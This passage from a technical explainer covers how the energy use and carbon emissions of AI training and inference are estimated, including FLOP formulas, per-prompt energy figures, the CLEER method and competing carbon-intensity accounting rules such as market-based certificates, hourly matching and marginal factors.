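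The formula also assumes that the model uses every parameter for every token. A mixture-of-experts model leaves most of them unused for any given token, because it contains many alternative sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. GShard-600B, a translation model from Google, has 619 billion parameters but uses about 0.25% of them per token, so putting the full parameter count into the formula would overstate the FLOPs by a factor of 400. Training it took 24 MWh, about a fiftieth of what GPT-3 needed, although GShard-600B has more than three times as many parameters.

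GShard is an extreme case, but DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open model, uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, so counting all of them would still produce an 18-fold error. Counting only the active parameters avoids this but makes the estimate too low, because moving tokens between experts on different chips takes time. Researchers at Meta found that A100s performed 160 trillion FLOPs per second on an ordinary model and 115 trillion on a mixture-of-experts model. Wang and colleagues collected evidence for corrections of between 1.4 and 2.0, and multiply their estimates by 1.5.

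### Five thousand models at once

Wang and colleagues used these methods to estimate the training emissions of 5,227 popular models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Their total was about 60,000 tonnes of CO2e, plus or minus 24,000 tonnes. The main obstacle was that developers disclosed so little. They reported electricity use for only 15 of the models and the training region for 54. They named the type of GPU for about 18% and gave the running time for 3%.

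They sorted the models into three tiers by how much the developer had disclosed:

| Tier | What is public | How the estimate works | Share of repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Type of chip and running time, or total FLOPs with good detail | Direct calculation | 11% |
| 2 | Enough to calculate FLOPs, but no hardware details or running time | Formula fitted to Tier 1 models, using FLOPs | 40% |
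| 3 | The parameter count at most | Formula fitted to Tier 1 models, using parameters, or the average of similar models | 49% |

The fitted formulas reflect patterns that the simple calculation leaves out. In Tier 2, multiplying the FLOPs by ten multiplies emissions by only about seven, perhaps because developers run their largest jobs on more efficient equipment. In Tier 3, doubling the parameters multiplies emissions by 2.7, presumably because larger models also train on more text.

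In the first of two checks on their method, Wang and colleagues compared their estimates with emissions that developers had disclosed. They removed 46 implausible entries, which left 292 models. One of the removed entries gave 5,380 tonnes for a model with seven billion parameters, nearly ten times the figure for GPT-3, although training it had taken about a hundredth of the FLOPs. Another gave 0.04 grams, about what running a GPU for one second would emit. They then set aside the models with the largest and smallest relative errors. Of the rest, 74% of the estimates were within a factor of two of the disclosed figure and 82% were within a factor of three. Putting the models with the largest and smallest errors back would lower the 74% only to about 72%.

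| Model | Estimated | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 25 t | 24.7 t |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 8,176 t | 8,930 t |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 30 t | 18 t |
| Llama 3 70B | 1,010 t | 1,900 t |

The estimate for Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, is 53% of the disclosed figure. Wang and colleagues assume that an H100 reaches 45% of its peak speed. If their other assumptions were right, an actual utilisation of about 24% would explain the whole gap, and that is higher than GPT-3 achieved. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, and without the correction of 1.5 its estimate would have been about 20 tonnes.

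A close match between an estimate and a disclosed figure doesn't prove that either is right, because most disclosed figures are calculations too. Hugging Face's emissions field relies on CodeCarbon, whose figures were too low in Fischer's tests.

In a second check, Wang and colleagues hid some of the data for Tier 1 models and estimated their emissions again with the lower-tier methods. The median error was 57% of the Tier 1 figure when they kept the FLOPs, as in Tier 2, and 99% when they kept only the parameters, as in Tier 3.

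A median error of 99% is poor, since estimating zero for every model would give a median error of 100%. An underestimate cannot be wrong by more than 100%, so a median of 99% means that nearly half the estimates were about double the true figure or more, unless some were a hundred times too low. One in ten had an error above 192%, meaning the estimate was more than 2.9 times the true figure, so Wang and colleagues are too generous in describing 90% of the Tier 3 estimates as within about a factor of two.

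Real cases are probably harder than the test, which kept each model's carbon intensity and GPU family, details that few developers disclose. The hidden models also seem to have been among those used to fit the formulas, and a formula usually does better on data it was fitted to. So a Tier 3 estimate can distinguish a model that emitted 10 tonnes from one that emitted 1,000, but it can't rank two models with similar emissions.

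### The estimate that was 88 times too high

The most famous error of this kind concerns an architecture search, in which software tries many variations of a model's design to find a better one. Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019) estimated in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* that one such search at Google had emitted 626,155 pounds (284 tonnes) of CO2e, about five times the lifetime emissions of an average American car, including its fuel.

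Google had reported that the search took 979 million training steps, but not how much electricity it used. Strubell and colleagues converted the steps into running time in two ways:

- A basic model took ten hours to complete 300,000 steps on a TPU v2, the type of chip Google had used. At that speed the search would take 32,623 hours on one TPU.
- A larger model took 84 hours to complete 300,000 steps on a machine with eight P100 GPUs. At that speed the search would take 274,120 hours on one such machine.

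"Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP" used measured power for GPUs, but Google hadn't published the power of its TPUs. The paper therefore left the TPU electricity for a neural architecture search blank and calculated only the GPU figure, which was 656 MWh at 1,515 watts and a PUE of 1.58.

Two years later Patterson and colleagues recalculated the figure from Google's own records. The three researchers who had run the search co-wrote the paper, and Strubell commented on a draft. The search had used 7.5 MWh and emitted 3.2 tonnes, so the earlier emissions estimate was 88 times too high. To save time and money, the researchers had tested the candidate designs on a small proxy task and scaled up only the best ones. The GPU calculation had counted every step as if it used a full-size model.

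Patterson and colleagues put the effect of this misunderstanding at 18.7 times. The other 4.7 came from Google's equipment, and the published inputs allow a rough split:

| Correction | Emissions afterwards | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | 284 t | |
| Small proxy task instead of full-size models | 15.2 t | 18.7 times |
| PUE of 1.10 instead of 1.58 | 10.6 t | 1.4 times |
| TPUs instead of GPUs | 3.2 t | 3.3 times |

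The grid played almost no part, because both calculations used about 0.43 kg of CO2e per kWh.

Strubell and colleagues had published the right running time for the search, 32,623 hours on TPUs. *Primer* (2021), a later Google paper, gives it as 1,360 days on a TPU v2, or 32,640 hours. Multiplying the 32,623 hours by the 208 watts that Patterson and colleagues measured per chip, and then by the PUE, gives 7.5 MWh. Strubell and colleagues could have done this calculation in 2019 if Google had published the chip's power.

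*Primer* also shows a safer way to estimate, which is to scale from a similar job that has been measured. The researchers had run a new search on the same type of chip, so they adjusted the 3.2 tonnes for the new search's running time, PUE and carbon intensity and got 2.06 tonnes. An outsider can do the same if the two jobs are alike enough.

Separately, many readers mistook the 2019 figure for the emissions from training a single model, which is how the popular press presented it, according to Patterson and colleagues. Strubell and colleagues estimated that training the large model once emitted 192 pounds, less than a three-thousandth as much.

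Patterson and colleagues also compared their figures with those from two online calculators. The ML Emissions Calculator gave between 0.53 and 1.64 times their result, and Green Algorithms gave between 0.91 and 2.42 times. The type of chip and the running time, which developers most often leave out, were known in that comparison. Even with those facts, an estimate can therefore be off by a factor of up to about two.

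### Energy per prompt

Answering a prompt needs about two FLOPs per active parameter for each token of output, because the model doesn't have to adjust its parameters. Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use* (2025) used this rule to estimate the energy of a typical prompt to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. Epoch AI is a research group that studies trends in AI. Its calculation has three steps:

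```
500 tokens × 2 × 100 billion active parameters   = 10¹⁴ FLOPs
10¹⁴ ÷ (989 trillion FLOPs per second × 10%)     = about 1 second on one H100
1 second × 1,500 W × 70%                        = 1,050 joules, or about 0.3 Wh
```

The 1,500 watts is the most that one H100 can draw, including its share of the power used by the server and building. The 70% reflects tests in which GPUs drew less than their maximum while answering prompts.

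OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4o. Epoch AI thought the model had about 200 billion parameters in total, but possibly 400 billion. For a cautious estimate, Epoch AI used the higher number and assumed that a quarter of the parameters were active, which is typical for some mixture-of-experts models. The chip's peak speed is another possible source of error. An H100 can perform 989 trillion FLOPs per second with 16-bit numbers and twice as many with 8-bit numbers. NVIDIA's published figures are twice as high as these because they assume a technique that skips multiplications by zero.

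The 10% utilisation estimate is based partly on prices. At its peak 8-bit speed, an H100 rented for $2 an hour could produce a million tokens from Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model, for about 22 cents. Companies charged about $3.50 on average. If they made no profit, their chips ran at about 6% of that peak speed, and any profit would mean a higher utilisation. That 6% is about 13% of the peak 16-bit speed, so 10% is a reasonable guess.

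### Batches, long answers and hidden reasoning

Utilisation is so low because a chip has to read the model's active parameters from memory for every token and spends much of its time waiting for them. Batching helps because the server reads the parameters once for the whole batch. The saving depends largely on how many prompts arrive at the same time, which outsiders can't see. *Dissecting Transformers* (Jain, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that batching and other serving optimisations can cut inference energy by up to 73%.

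An accurate measurement can be misleading if it was taken without batching. The BLOOM team measured about 4 Wh per prompt, but their research service handled only 558 requests an hour, one at a time. A commercial service with a model of the same size would have used much less per prompt by batching requests.

The estimate also scales with the length of the answer, because the number of FLOPs is proportional to the number of output tokens. Epoch AI assumed 500 tokens, although the average answer in a large set of chatbot conversations had fewer than 270. Long inputs also increase electricity use. Epoch AI calculated that a prompt with 10,000 tokens of text attached would take about 2.5 Wh, and one with 100,000 tokens almost 40 Wh. It assumed that the computation needed to read the input grows with the square of its length, which newer methods may avoid.

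Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and the company may hide those steps from the user. An outsider who counts the words on the screen will then miss most of the text the model generates. When Epoch AI sent five questions to OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, both produced about 2.5 times as many tokens as GPT-4o. OpenAI does report the full token count, including hidden tokens, to programmers who use its paid interface.

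Epoch AI's result was a tenth of an estimate that journalists and researchers had been quoting for two years. In 2023 Alex de Vries, a data scientist, had put the energy of a ChatGPT prompt at about 3 Wh. The inputs were quite different:

| | de Vries | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 175 billion | 100 billion active |
| Chip | A100 | H100 |
| Input tokens | 4,000 | too few to matter |
| Output tokens | 2,000 | 500 |
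| Power per chip, with overheads | 800 W | 1,050 W |
| Energy per prompt | about 3 Wh | about 0.3 Wh |

Epoch AI considers the number of tokens the most important difference, and 2,000 tokens is a very long answer to an ordinary question. The other differences reflect two years of progress in chips and models, as well as different judgements. But the inputs in the table don't fully explain the gap between the estimates. Putting de Vries's output tokens, parameters, chip and power into Epoch AI's formula gives about 5 Wh even before counting the input, which is more than the 2023 estimate. That estimate must have been more optimistic about something else, most likely utilisation.

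Later disclosures were close to Epoch AI's estimate of 0.3 Wh for a short text prompt. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave 0.34 Wh for an average ChatGPT prompt in June 2025, and Google measured 0.24 Wh for Gemini. These figures make the estimate more believable but don't confirm its inputs, since a model twice as large at twice the utilisation would give the same result. Altman didn't explain which equipment his figure covers. Epoch AI found that other plausible assumptions would give 0.1 to 4 Wh.

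### One model, two answers

Direct tests avoid guesses about size and utilisation, but their results can also disagree. Elsworth and colleagues compared published results for Llama 3.1 70B, an open model that anyone can run on their own hardware. One method gave about 1.7 Wh per prompt (580 prompts per kilowatt-hour) and another about 0.28 Wh (3,600 prompts per kilowatt-hour), a sixfold difference.

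The benchmarks differ in what they count and how they run the model. AI Energy Score sends prompts one at a time to make results easy to compare, and counts mainly the GPU. Its suggested correction is to add 30% for the rest of the server and use a PUE of 1.2. ML.ENERGY is designed to resemble a busy commercial service and varies the batch size.

Counting more equipment can't explain most of the gap, because AI Energy Score's suggested additions come to a factor of only 1.56. That would leave a factor of about four, roughly what serving optimisations can achieve. Differences in the prompts or the chips may also have contributed. Someone choosing between the two figures should therefore ask how many prompts the real service handles at once.

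### Using open models to estimate closed ones

Outsiders can't run a closed model on their own hardware to measure its electricity use. When reporters asked OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for energy figures in 2025, they got nothing useful and turned to open models instead, as the programmer Simon Willison noted. Their estimates ran from 114 joules per response for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to 6,706 joules, about 59 times as much, for one with 405 billion. Readers can't do much with that range without knowing which Llama model most resembles ChatGPT.

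CLEER, which the consultancy Sustainable AI Group released in September 2026, is an attempt to choose the stand-ins systematically. The name is short for Closed-model Latent Energy Estimation Range. It works in stages:

1. The team ran more than 20 open models, with between 20 billion and 2.8 trillion parameters, in over 2,400 tests. They varied the hardware, the batch size and the way the model was split across chips, and recorded energy and performance.
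2. For each closed model, they looked for the open models whose performance was most similar to what users observe.
3. They used the measured power of those open models to project the energy per token of the closed one, and expressed the result as a range.

Performance here presumably means speed, such as how quickly tokens arrive, since an outsider can time it and relate it to power through tests. The team also calibrated the estimates against the few figures companies have disclosed.

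Google's Gemini models needed a different method because they run on TPUs and outsiders have no tool for measuring a TPU's energy. Sustainable AI Group started from Google's published figure for accelerator energy and adjusted it using Gemini's observed performance, the published power of TPUs and assumptions about how Google deploys them.

For the same task, the estimates differed by more than 30 times between models. Within one company's range, the most capable models used nearly four times as much energy on average as the lightweight ones. The kind of use mattered about as much as the model. A typical agentic session, in which the model works through a long task such as writing software, used 27 times as much energy as a typical chat, and a heavy session used over 100 times as much. The cheaper model had the higher estimated energy use in about one in five comparisons, so price was an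 imperfect guide.

These are differences between models and between uses, so they don't measure how wrong any single estimate might be. They also leave out differences in how many tokens each model writes, because Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard* gives every model the same number of tokens and compares only energy per token. A model that writes 2.5 times as many hidden reasoning tokens would use about 2.5 times as much energy as the comparison suggests.

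Speed is weak evidence of energy use if the estimator doesn't know the batch size. A small model in a large batch can answer each user at the same speed as a large model in a small batch while using far less energy per token. Luo and colleagues' server used about three times as much energy per token at one request per second as at 16. CLEER's estimate will be too high if a company's batches are larger than those in the matching tests, and too low if the company's servers are often half empty.

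Companies also use techniques that change speed and energy by different amounts, such as speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts the next few tokens and the large model checks them. If a company uses it but the matching open model was tested without it, the closed model will look smaller than it is. The match is also less reliable when a closed model runs on chips that the team didn't test, or has a design that no open model shares.

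Calibration brings a different risk because only a few companies have disclosed any figures. If one of those figures covers less equipment than CLEER assumes, the error would pass into the estimates for many models. The ranking of the models could still be roughly right, but every absolute figure would be too low. CLEER is therefore more reliable for choosing the more efficient of two models than for reporting a company's total electricity use.

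The team could test the matching step by withholding one open model's measurements and predicting them from those of the other models, much as Wang and colleagues did with training data. Good predictions would show that models with similar performance use similar amounts of energy under test conditions, but only a measurement from OpenAI or Anthropic can show whether the company serves its models under those conditions. Sustainable AI Group intends to replace its estimates with such measurements if companies publish them.

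## The carbon intensity of the electricity

Carbon intensity, the next factor in the formula, converts electricity into emissions and can change the result more than any other factor. A kilowatt-hour causes a few grams of CO2e in Sweden and several hundred on a grid that relies on coal. Some of the uncertainty disappears once a developer names the data centre's location. But "carbon intensity" has several definitions, so two estimators who know exactly where and when a job ran can still choose values that differ by a factor of three or more.

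### When the region is unknown

BLOOM trained in France, where nuclear plants supply most of the electricity, at 57 g of CO2e per kWh. The figure for GPT-3 is 429 g, close to the US average at the time. BLOOM's training emitted about 25 tonnes, and GPT-3's 1,287 MWh works out at 552 tonnes, or 22 times as much. Bashir, Grimaldi and colleagues, in *Amortizing AI Training Carbon Footprint*, attribute the largest share of the gap to the grid. The numbers support them, since GPT-3 used about three times as much electricity, at 7.5 times the carbon intensity. (They give 502 tonnes for GPT-3, which is what the calculation yields without the PUE of 1.10.)

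Wang and colleagues' survey showed that few developers say where they trained their models. Outsiders can use the world average of about 470 g instead, but it is 10% too high for GPT-3 and eight times the actual figure for BLOOM. Knowing the country helps a lot if it is France but much less if it is the United States, because the EPA's regional averages there range from roughly 120 g in upstate New York to more than 500 g in parts of the Midwest.

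For inference, Berget AI's *New open-source method shows the same AI request emits 8.5 times more* (2026) follows one request through four places. Berget AI is a Swedish company that runs open models for customers. Its example is a typical request to Kimi K3, a Chinese open model, on identical hardware:

| Place | Carbon intensity | Source of the figure | Emissions per request |
|---|---|---|---|
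| Sweden | 8 g/kWh | International Energy Agency | 0.38 g |
| Ireland | 224 g/kWh | SEAI, the Irish energy agency | 1.6 g |
| Germany | 337 g/kWh | Ember, an energy think tank | 2.5 g |
| Texas | 333 g/kWh | EPA | 3.2 g |

The Texas grid is about 40 times as carbon-intensive as the Swedish one, but the request emits only 8.5 times as much in Texas as in Sweden. This is because Berget AI counts about 0.34 g per request for manufacturing the hardware. That amount is the same everywhere and makes up 89% of the Swedish total.

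Germany and Texas have almost the same carbon intensity, yet the request emits 28% more in Texas. Subtracting the 0.34 g from each figure and dividing the rest by the carbon intensity gives the electricity used, about 5.2 Wh in Sweden, 6.4 Wh in Germany and 8.6 Wh in Texas. These differences are probably due to cooling, since Berget AI assumes a PUE of about 1.15 in the Nordic countries and up to 1.8 in hot climates. With Swedish cooling, the request would emit about 2.1 g in Texas, so the grid alone makes emissions there about 5.5 times those in Sweden.

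Berget AI corrected these figures on the day it published them, after a review of the sources for the grid data. An earlier version gave 1.2 g for Ireland, 2.1 g for Germany and 3.9 g for Texas. The review changed all three estimates for the same request, raising Ireland's by a third and lowering Texas's by 18%.

### Yearly and hourly values

Governments usually publish a carbon intensity for a whole year, while grid operators and data companies publish values for each hour or even every five minutes. The two calculations are:

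```
yearly method: total kWh × average carbon intensity for the year
hourly method: sum over all hours of (kWh used in the hour × carbon intensity in that hour)
```

The ten-hour job from the worked example used 8.4 kWh on a grid that averages 332 g per kWh. Suppose night wind lowers the grid's intensity to 250 g for ten hours, and it is 390 g for the other 14, which still averages 332 g. The yearly method gives 2.8 kg whenever the job runs. The hourly method gives 2.1 kg if the job runs in the ten windy hours and 3.3 kg if it runs entirely in the other 14.

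Estimates based on a grid's yearly average carbon intensity differ from those based on hourly values when electricity use correlates, positively or negatively, with the grid's carbon intensity. A chatbot that is busiest in the early evening, when solar output fades and gas plants start up, will have higher emissions than the yearly average suggests. On a grid with a lot of solar power, a chatbot that is busiest at midday will have lower emissions than the average suggests.

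Yearly values are also out of date by the time anyone uses them. Elsworth and colleagues applied Google's 2024 factors to prompts from May 2025. The location-based factor, which reflects the local grids, fell 6% between 2023 and 2024, so a one-year delay probably causes an error of about that size. Berget AI's figure for Texas in October 2026 describes the grid of 2023.

*Ichnos+* (2026), which covers the footprint of scientific computing, recommends using the most detailed carbon-intensity value available for the time and place of the job. This requires a log of when the job ran, which many organisations don't keep.

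### Emissions at the power station and over the life cycle

A gas plant emits CO2 from its chimney, but gas wells and pipelines also leak methane. Wind turbines and reactors emit almost nothing while they run, but making the steel and concrete for them does. A generation-only factor counts the power station. A life-cycle factor adds the fuel supply and the construction of the plant. The IPCC's 2014 assessment gives these median values:

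| Source | At the power station | Life cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | 760 g/kWh | 820 g/kWh |
| Gas, efficient plant | 370 g/kWh | 490 g/kWh |
| Hydropower | 0 | 24 g/kWh |
| Nuclear | 0 | 12 g/kWh |
| Onshore wind | 0 | 11 g/kWh |

For gas, the life-cycle value is about a third higher than the generation-only value. On a clean grid the difference in grams is small, but the ratio can be large. Sweden's electricity comes mostly from hydropower, nuclear and wind, and any mix of the three has a life-cycle value of at least 11 g. Berget AI's 8 g for Sweden must therefore be a generation-only figure.

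Its comparison of Texas with Germany uses figures that count different emissions. The Texan figure uses the EPA's regional factors, which count emissions at the power station, while the German figure comes from Ember, which uses life-cycle values. Gas supplies a little under half of Texas's electricity, so adding the IPCC's extra 120 g per kWh for gas alone would raise the Texan figure by more than 50 g per kWh. The two grids look equal in the table, but Texas would be clearly higher if both figures covered the same emissions.

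The choice between counting methane's warming over 20 years or over 100 also affects estimates for gas-fired electricity, because some gas leaks before it reaches the plant. A plant that turns half of its gas's energy into electricity burns about 145 g of methane per kWh, which produces 400 g of CO2. If 2% of the gas escapes on the way from the well, another 3 g of methane reaches the air. Methane warms about 30 times as much as the same weight of CO2 over 100 years and about 83 times as much over 20, so the leak raises the plant's carbon intensity to 490 g of CO2e per kWh on the 100-year measure or 650 g on the 20-year one. The real leak rate is unknown, since it differs between gas fields and nobody meters every well and valve.

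### Imported electricity

Grids trade electricity. A production-based factor covers the plants inside a region, and a consumption-based factor covers the electricity that people in the region use, including imports:

```
consumption intensity = (emissions of local plants + imports × exporter's intensity)
                        ÷ (local generation + imports)
```

If a small country generates 80 MWh in an hour at 50 g per kWh and imports 20 MWh from a neighbour at 600 g per kWh, its production-based intensity is 50 g per kWh, but its consumption-based intensity is (80 × 50 + 20 × 600) ÷ 100, or 160 g per kWh, more than three times as high. For a large region that trades little, the two are nearly equal.

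A neighbouring grid that exports electricity may import it too, perhaps from the same small country it supplies, so its carbon intensity depends on that of other grids. Data companies handle this with flow tracing, which treats each grid as a pool where all incoming electricity mixes evenly. Exports then have the same mix as the pool, and the companies solve the equations for all the regions together. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) names flow tracing as one of the methods behind commercial carbon data, along with records of which plants ran and what they burned. The assumption of even mixing is a sensible convention, but an estimator can't confirm it by measuring the current, because electricity carries no record of its source.

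### The local grid and the clean-energy contract

All the factors so far describe the grid around the data centre, so an inventory that uses them is location-based. A market-based inventory uses the electricity the company has contracts for. The owner of a wind or solar farm receives an energy attribute certificate for each megawatt-hour the farm generates. The owner can sell the certificate with the electricity or separately, and whoever holds it may report one megawatt-hour of their electricity use as wind or solar power. A company that uses 100 MWh on a 400 g/kWh grid has location-based emissions of 40 tonnes. If it buys 100 certificates from a solar farm, its market-based emissions are zero.

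Schneider, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Life-Cycle Emissions of AI Hardware*, describe how loosely the current rules tie a certificate to the electricity a company uses. The certificate can come from any time of year and from anywhere in a large market, such as the United States and Canada together, or most of Europe. A data centre in Virginia can therefore use certificates for solar power generated in California in summer to cover the electricity it uses on a winter night.

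They also calculated Google's 2023 carbon intensity under a stricter rule, hourly matching, which counts clean electricity only if a plant generates it on the same grid in the same hour. For example, a data centre may use 10 MWh by day and 10 MWh by night, and have a contract for a solar farm that generates 20 MWh by day. Under annual matching, the contract covers all the electricity, so the calculated emissions are zero. Under hourly matching, it covers only the daytime 10 MWh. If the grid's intensity at night is 400 g per kWh, the calculated emissions are 4 tonnes, an average of 200 g per kWh.

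The median Gemini prompt, which used 0.24 Wh across servers, idle machines and cooling, emits these amounts under each of Google's factors:

| Method and year | Carbon intensity | Electricity emissions per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Location-based, 2023 | 366 g/kWh | 0.088 g |
| Hourly matching, 2023 | 212 g/kWh | 0.051 g |
| Market-based, 2023 | 135 g/kWh | 0.032 g |
| Location-based, 2024 | 345 g/kWh | 0.083 g |
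| Market-based, 2024 | 94 g/kWh | 0.023 g |

Elsworth and colleagues used the last row and added 0.010 g for hardware to get the published 0.03 g. With the location-based factor for the same year, the total would be 0.093 g, nearly three times as much. The factors are averages over all of Google's data centres, so even the location-based figure doesn't describe the places where the prompts ran.

The accounting method also affects how much progress Google can report. Elsworth and colleagues report that from May 2024 to May 2025, energy per prompt fell 33-fold and market-based electricity emissions per prompt fell 47-fold. The location-based emission factor hardly changed in that time, so emissions calculated with it would have fallen about 35-fold. Most of the improvement appears under either method, and the rest depends on how much credit a company should get for its clean-energy contracts.

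Mixing the methods can leave some emissions out of everyone's accounts. Suppose wind supplies half of a grid's electricity and gas at 400 g supplies the other half, for an average of 200 g. Company A uses half of all the electricity and buys certificates for all the wind power, so it reports zero. The other customers are left with the gas and should report 400 g, the carbon intensity of the residual mix, meaning the electricity that nobody has claimed. If they use the grid average of 200 g instead, they count half of the wind a second time, and the reports add up to only half of the real emissions.

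*Untangling Carbon-free Energy Attribution and Carbon Intensity Estimation for Carbon-aware Computing* (2023) examines how this double counting affects decisions. Some software delays work until the grid looks clean, but the grid may look clean only because of wind and solar power that another company has already claimed. In a case study of electric-car charging in California, the reported savings differed from the actual ones by up to 156%. The study describes this result as preliminary, and the size of the gap depends on the share of clean power that companies have claimed.

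### The dispute over hourly matching

GHG Protocol, whose standards most large companies use to report their emissions, sets the rules for both methods. It calls emissions from purchased electricity "Scope 2". Since 2015 its guidance has required companies to report a location-based figure and, where they have information about contracts, a market-based one. In an update on the revision of these rules, GHG Protocol acknowledged that companies can report zero emissions based on certificates that may not help clean up the grid.

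The GHG Protocol's draft rules, open for comment from October 2025 to January 2026, would require large organisations to match certificates to their electricity use hour by hour. The clean electricity would also have to come from a plant that could plausibly deliver it to the place of use. Smaller organisations could keep matching annually, and existing long-term contracts would get special treatment. Its *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026) covers nearly 1,100 responses from 56 countries and reports low support for hourly matching as proposed, particularly among companies and industry groups.

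Supporters argue that a company should claim to use clean power only if that power was available when and where the company needed it. A buyer who has to cover winter nights will also pay for wind, batteries or nuclear power, not just more solar farms in places that already have plenty. Some supporters also want to count only newer plants, because buying a certificate from a 40-year-old dam doesn't finance anything new.

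Opponents answer that certificates record what a company buys and shouldn't be expected to follow the physical flow of electricity. They also expect the data, auditing and suitable contracts needed for hourly matching to cost so much that many companies would stop buying clean power voluntarily. Under yearly matching, even a small firm in a region with little renewable energy can help fund a wind farm elsewhere.

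Schneider and colleagues cite energy-system modeling studies in which hourly, local matching cuts grid emissions more than yearly matching, even when a company covers less than 100% of its use. These studies support the claim that hourly buyers achieve more, but they are weaker evidence against the opponents' prediction that there would be fewer buyers, which depends on how companies react to a rule that doesn't exist yet. Google has an interest in the outcome because in 2020 it set a goal of running on hourly-matched clean power by 2030, though the stricter rule would have raised its own 2023 factor by 57%.

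GHG Protocol has not settled its rules for market-based figures. In a straw poll, a supermajority of its board members backed the idea of two separate figures, according to the summary of a July 2026 meeting, GHG Protocol's *Independent Standard Board* (2026). One would have strict requirements on time and place, and the other would keep yearly matching and broad or no geographic limits. Companies could make different public claims with each. The board has not decided whether companies must report both, either or only the strict one. According to Trellis' *GHG Protocol adjusts standards update timelines*, GHG Protocol's chief executive, Tim Mohin, said that a plurality of respondents wanted a more rigorous standard but disagreed about the details.

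The new rules will be part of a joint standard with ISO, the International Organization for Standardization. GHG Protocol (2026) expects a public consultation on the standard in the second quarter of 2027 and publication in the fourth quarter of 2028. Until then the 2015 guidance applies, and a developer can keep using yearly certificates to report low emissions.

Other organizations are acting before the text is final. The Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi), which sets standards for companies' climate targets, has made hourly matching optional for now, Trellis reports. But it will require major electricity users to disclose how closely their use matches renewable generation by the hour, according to *New climate standards could expose gaps in corporate ‘100% renewable’ tariffs* (Wright, 2026). Outsiders could use such a disclosure from a cloud company to calculate an hourly-matched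 figure themselves. *A smarter way to track and buy clean energy* (Stauffer, 2026) describes how Google is expanding its use of certificates that record the hour of generation.

### The emissions of one more kilowatt-hour

The factors discussed so far are averages, in that they divide some total of emissions by some total of electricity. A marginal factor measures how much emissions change when demand changes:

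```
average intensity  = total emissions ÷ total electricity
marginal intensity = extra emissions ÷ extra electricity
```

A grid needs 100 MWh in one hour. Wind and nuclear plants supply 60 MWh and emit nothing, and gas plants supply 40 MWh at 400 g per kWh. Total emissions are 16 tonnes, so the average intensity is 160 g per kWh. A data centre then starts a job that needs one more MWh. The wind and nuclear plants are already producing all they can, so a gas plant must supply it, and the marginal intensity is 400 g per kWh.

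The marginal intensity can be lower than the average. If a grid gets 80 MWh from coal at 900 g per kWh and 20 MWh from gas at 400 g, the average is 800 g, but the marginal value is 400 g when a gas plant meets the extra demand. On a very windy night, operators may have to curtail wind power, switching turbines off because the grid can't use all their output. An extra job could then run on wind power that would otherwise be wasted, with a marginal intensity near zero.

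The EPA uses both kinds of factor for the United States. Its online emissions calculator has assigned 394 g of CO2 to each kilowatt-hour used and 699 g, 1.8 times as much, to each kilowatt-hour saved.

Four widely used datasets show how many of these choices can differ at once:

| Dataset | Time step | Emissions counted | Covers imports | Kind of factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPA regional factors (eGRID) | Year | Power station | No | Average |
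| Ember | Year | Life cycle | No | Average |
| Electricity Maps | Hour | Life cycle | Yes | Average |
| WattTime | Five minutes | Power station | Not applicable | Marginal |

Electricity Maps is a data company and WattTime is a non-profit. The table shows the figures each of the four sources is best known for, though some also publish other versions. An estimator who switches from the EPA's figure to one from Electricity Maps changes the time step, the emissions counted and the treatment of imports together, so it is hard to tell which change caused the difference in the estimate.

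### Why nobody can observe marginal emissions

Measuring the extra emissions from a job would require comparing the same hour with and without it, but only one of the two ever happens. A marginal factor is therefore always estimated with a model, however accurate the power stations' meters are.

One way to estimate marginal emissions is to simulate the grid. The simulation ranks the power stations by cost, switches them on in order until supply meets demand, and repeats the calculation with slightly higher demand. The difference in emissions is the marginal value, and its accuracy depends on the assumptions about fuel prices, maintenance and bottlenecks in the power lines.

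Another approach estimates marginal intensity from past data. If generation rose by 1,000 MWh from one hour to the next and emissions rose by 450 tonnes, the marginal intensity appears to be 450 g per kWh. But the wind may have dropped in the same hour, so gas plants were replacing lost wind power as well as meeting new demand. Researchers can try to separate these effects by fitting a statistical model to thousands of similar hours, although they can't rule out every hidden cause.

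Marginal carbon intensity depends on what emissions would have been if demand had been different, which nobody can measure. Modellers can test whether their method predicts changes in total emissions for hours left out of the data used to fit it, but two providers can still give different marginal values for the same hour, and no measurement can show which is right.

Marginal values also vary erratically. *A Systematic Evaluation of the Potential of Carbon-Aware Execution for Scientific Workflows* (2025) plots average and marginal carbon intensity for two consecutive Fridays, 20 and 27 January 2023. The average followed a similar curve on both days, but the marginal curves were very different. A cluster operator scheduling tomorrow's jobs can forecast the average fairly well from last week's data, but that data is little help in forecasting the marginal value.

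### Short-run and long-run effects

Over a few hours, extra demand can only make existing power stations run more. Energy economists call the resulting emissions the operating margin. Over several years, lasting demand also leads companies to build new plants, whose emissions are called the build margin.

Suppose the operating margin on a grid is 450 g per kWh, because gas and some coal plants respond to extra demand, and the build margin is 150 g, because most new capacity is wind and solar with a little gas. The combined factor is 300 g if the two are weighted equally, and 375 g if the operating margin gets three-quarters of the weight. A job that runs once for ten hours doesn't affect what gets built, so 450 g suits it best. A data centre that will draw 100 megawatts for 15 years may well affect it, so a value closer to 150 g could be right.

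The long-run value is even harder to estimate than the short-run one. Both require a counterfactual, but the long-run value also depends on planning permits, subsidies and turbine prices years ahead, which are unknown.

Berget AI plans to add marginal estimates that cover both existing and new plants, and warns that they may change the Swedish result significantly. Extra demand in Sweden can reduce the power available for export, and a fossil-fuel plant in another country may then generate the missing power. For example, if the marginal intensity were 400 g, the Swedish request would cause about 2.4 g of emissions, six times the published 0.38 g and nearly as much as the average-based figure for Germany.

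### Which decisions suit which factor

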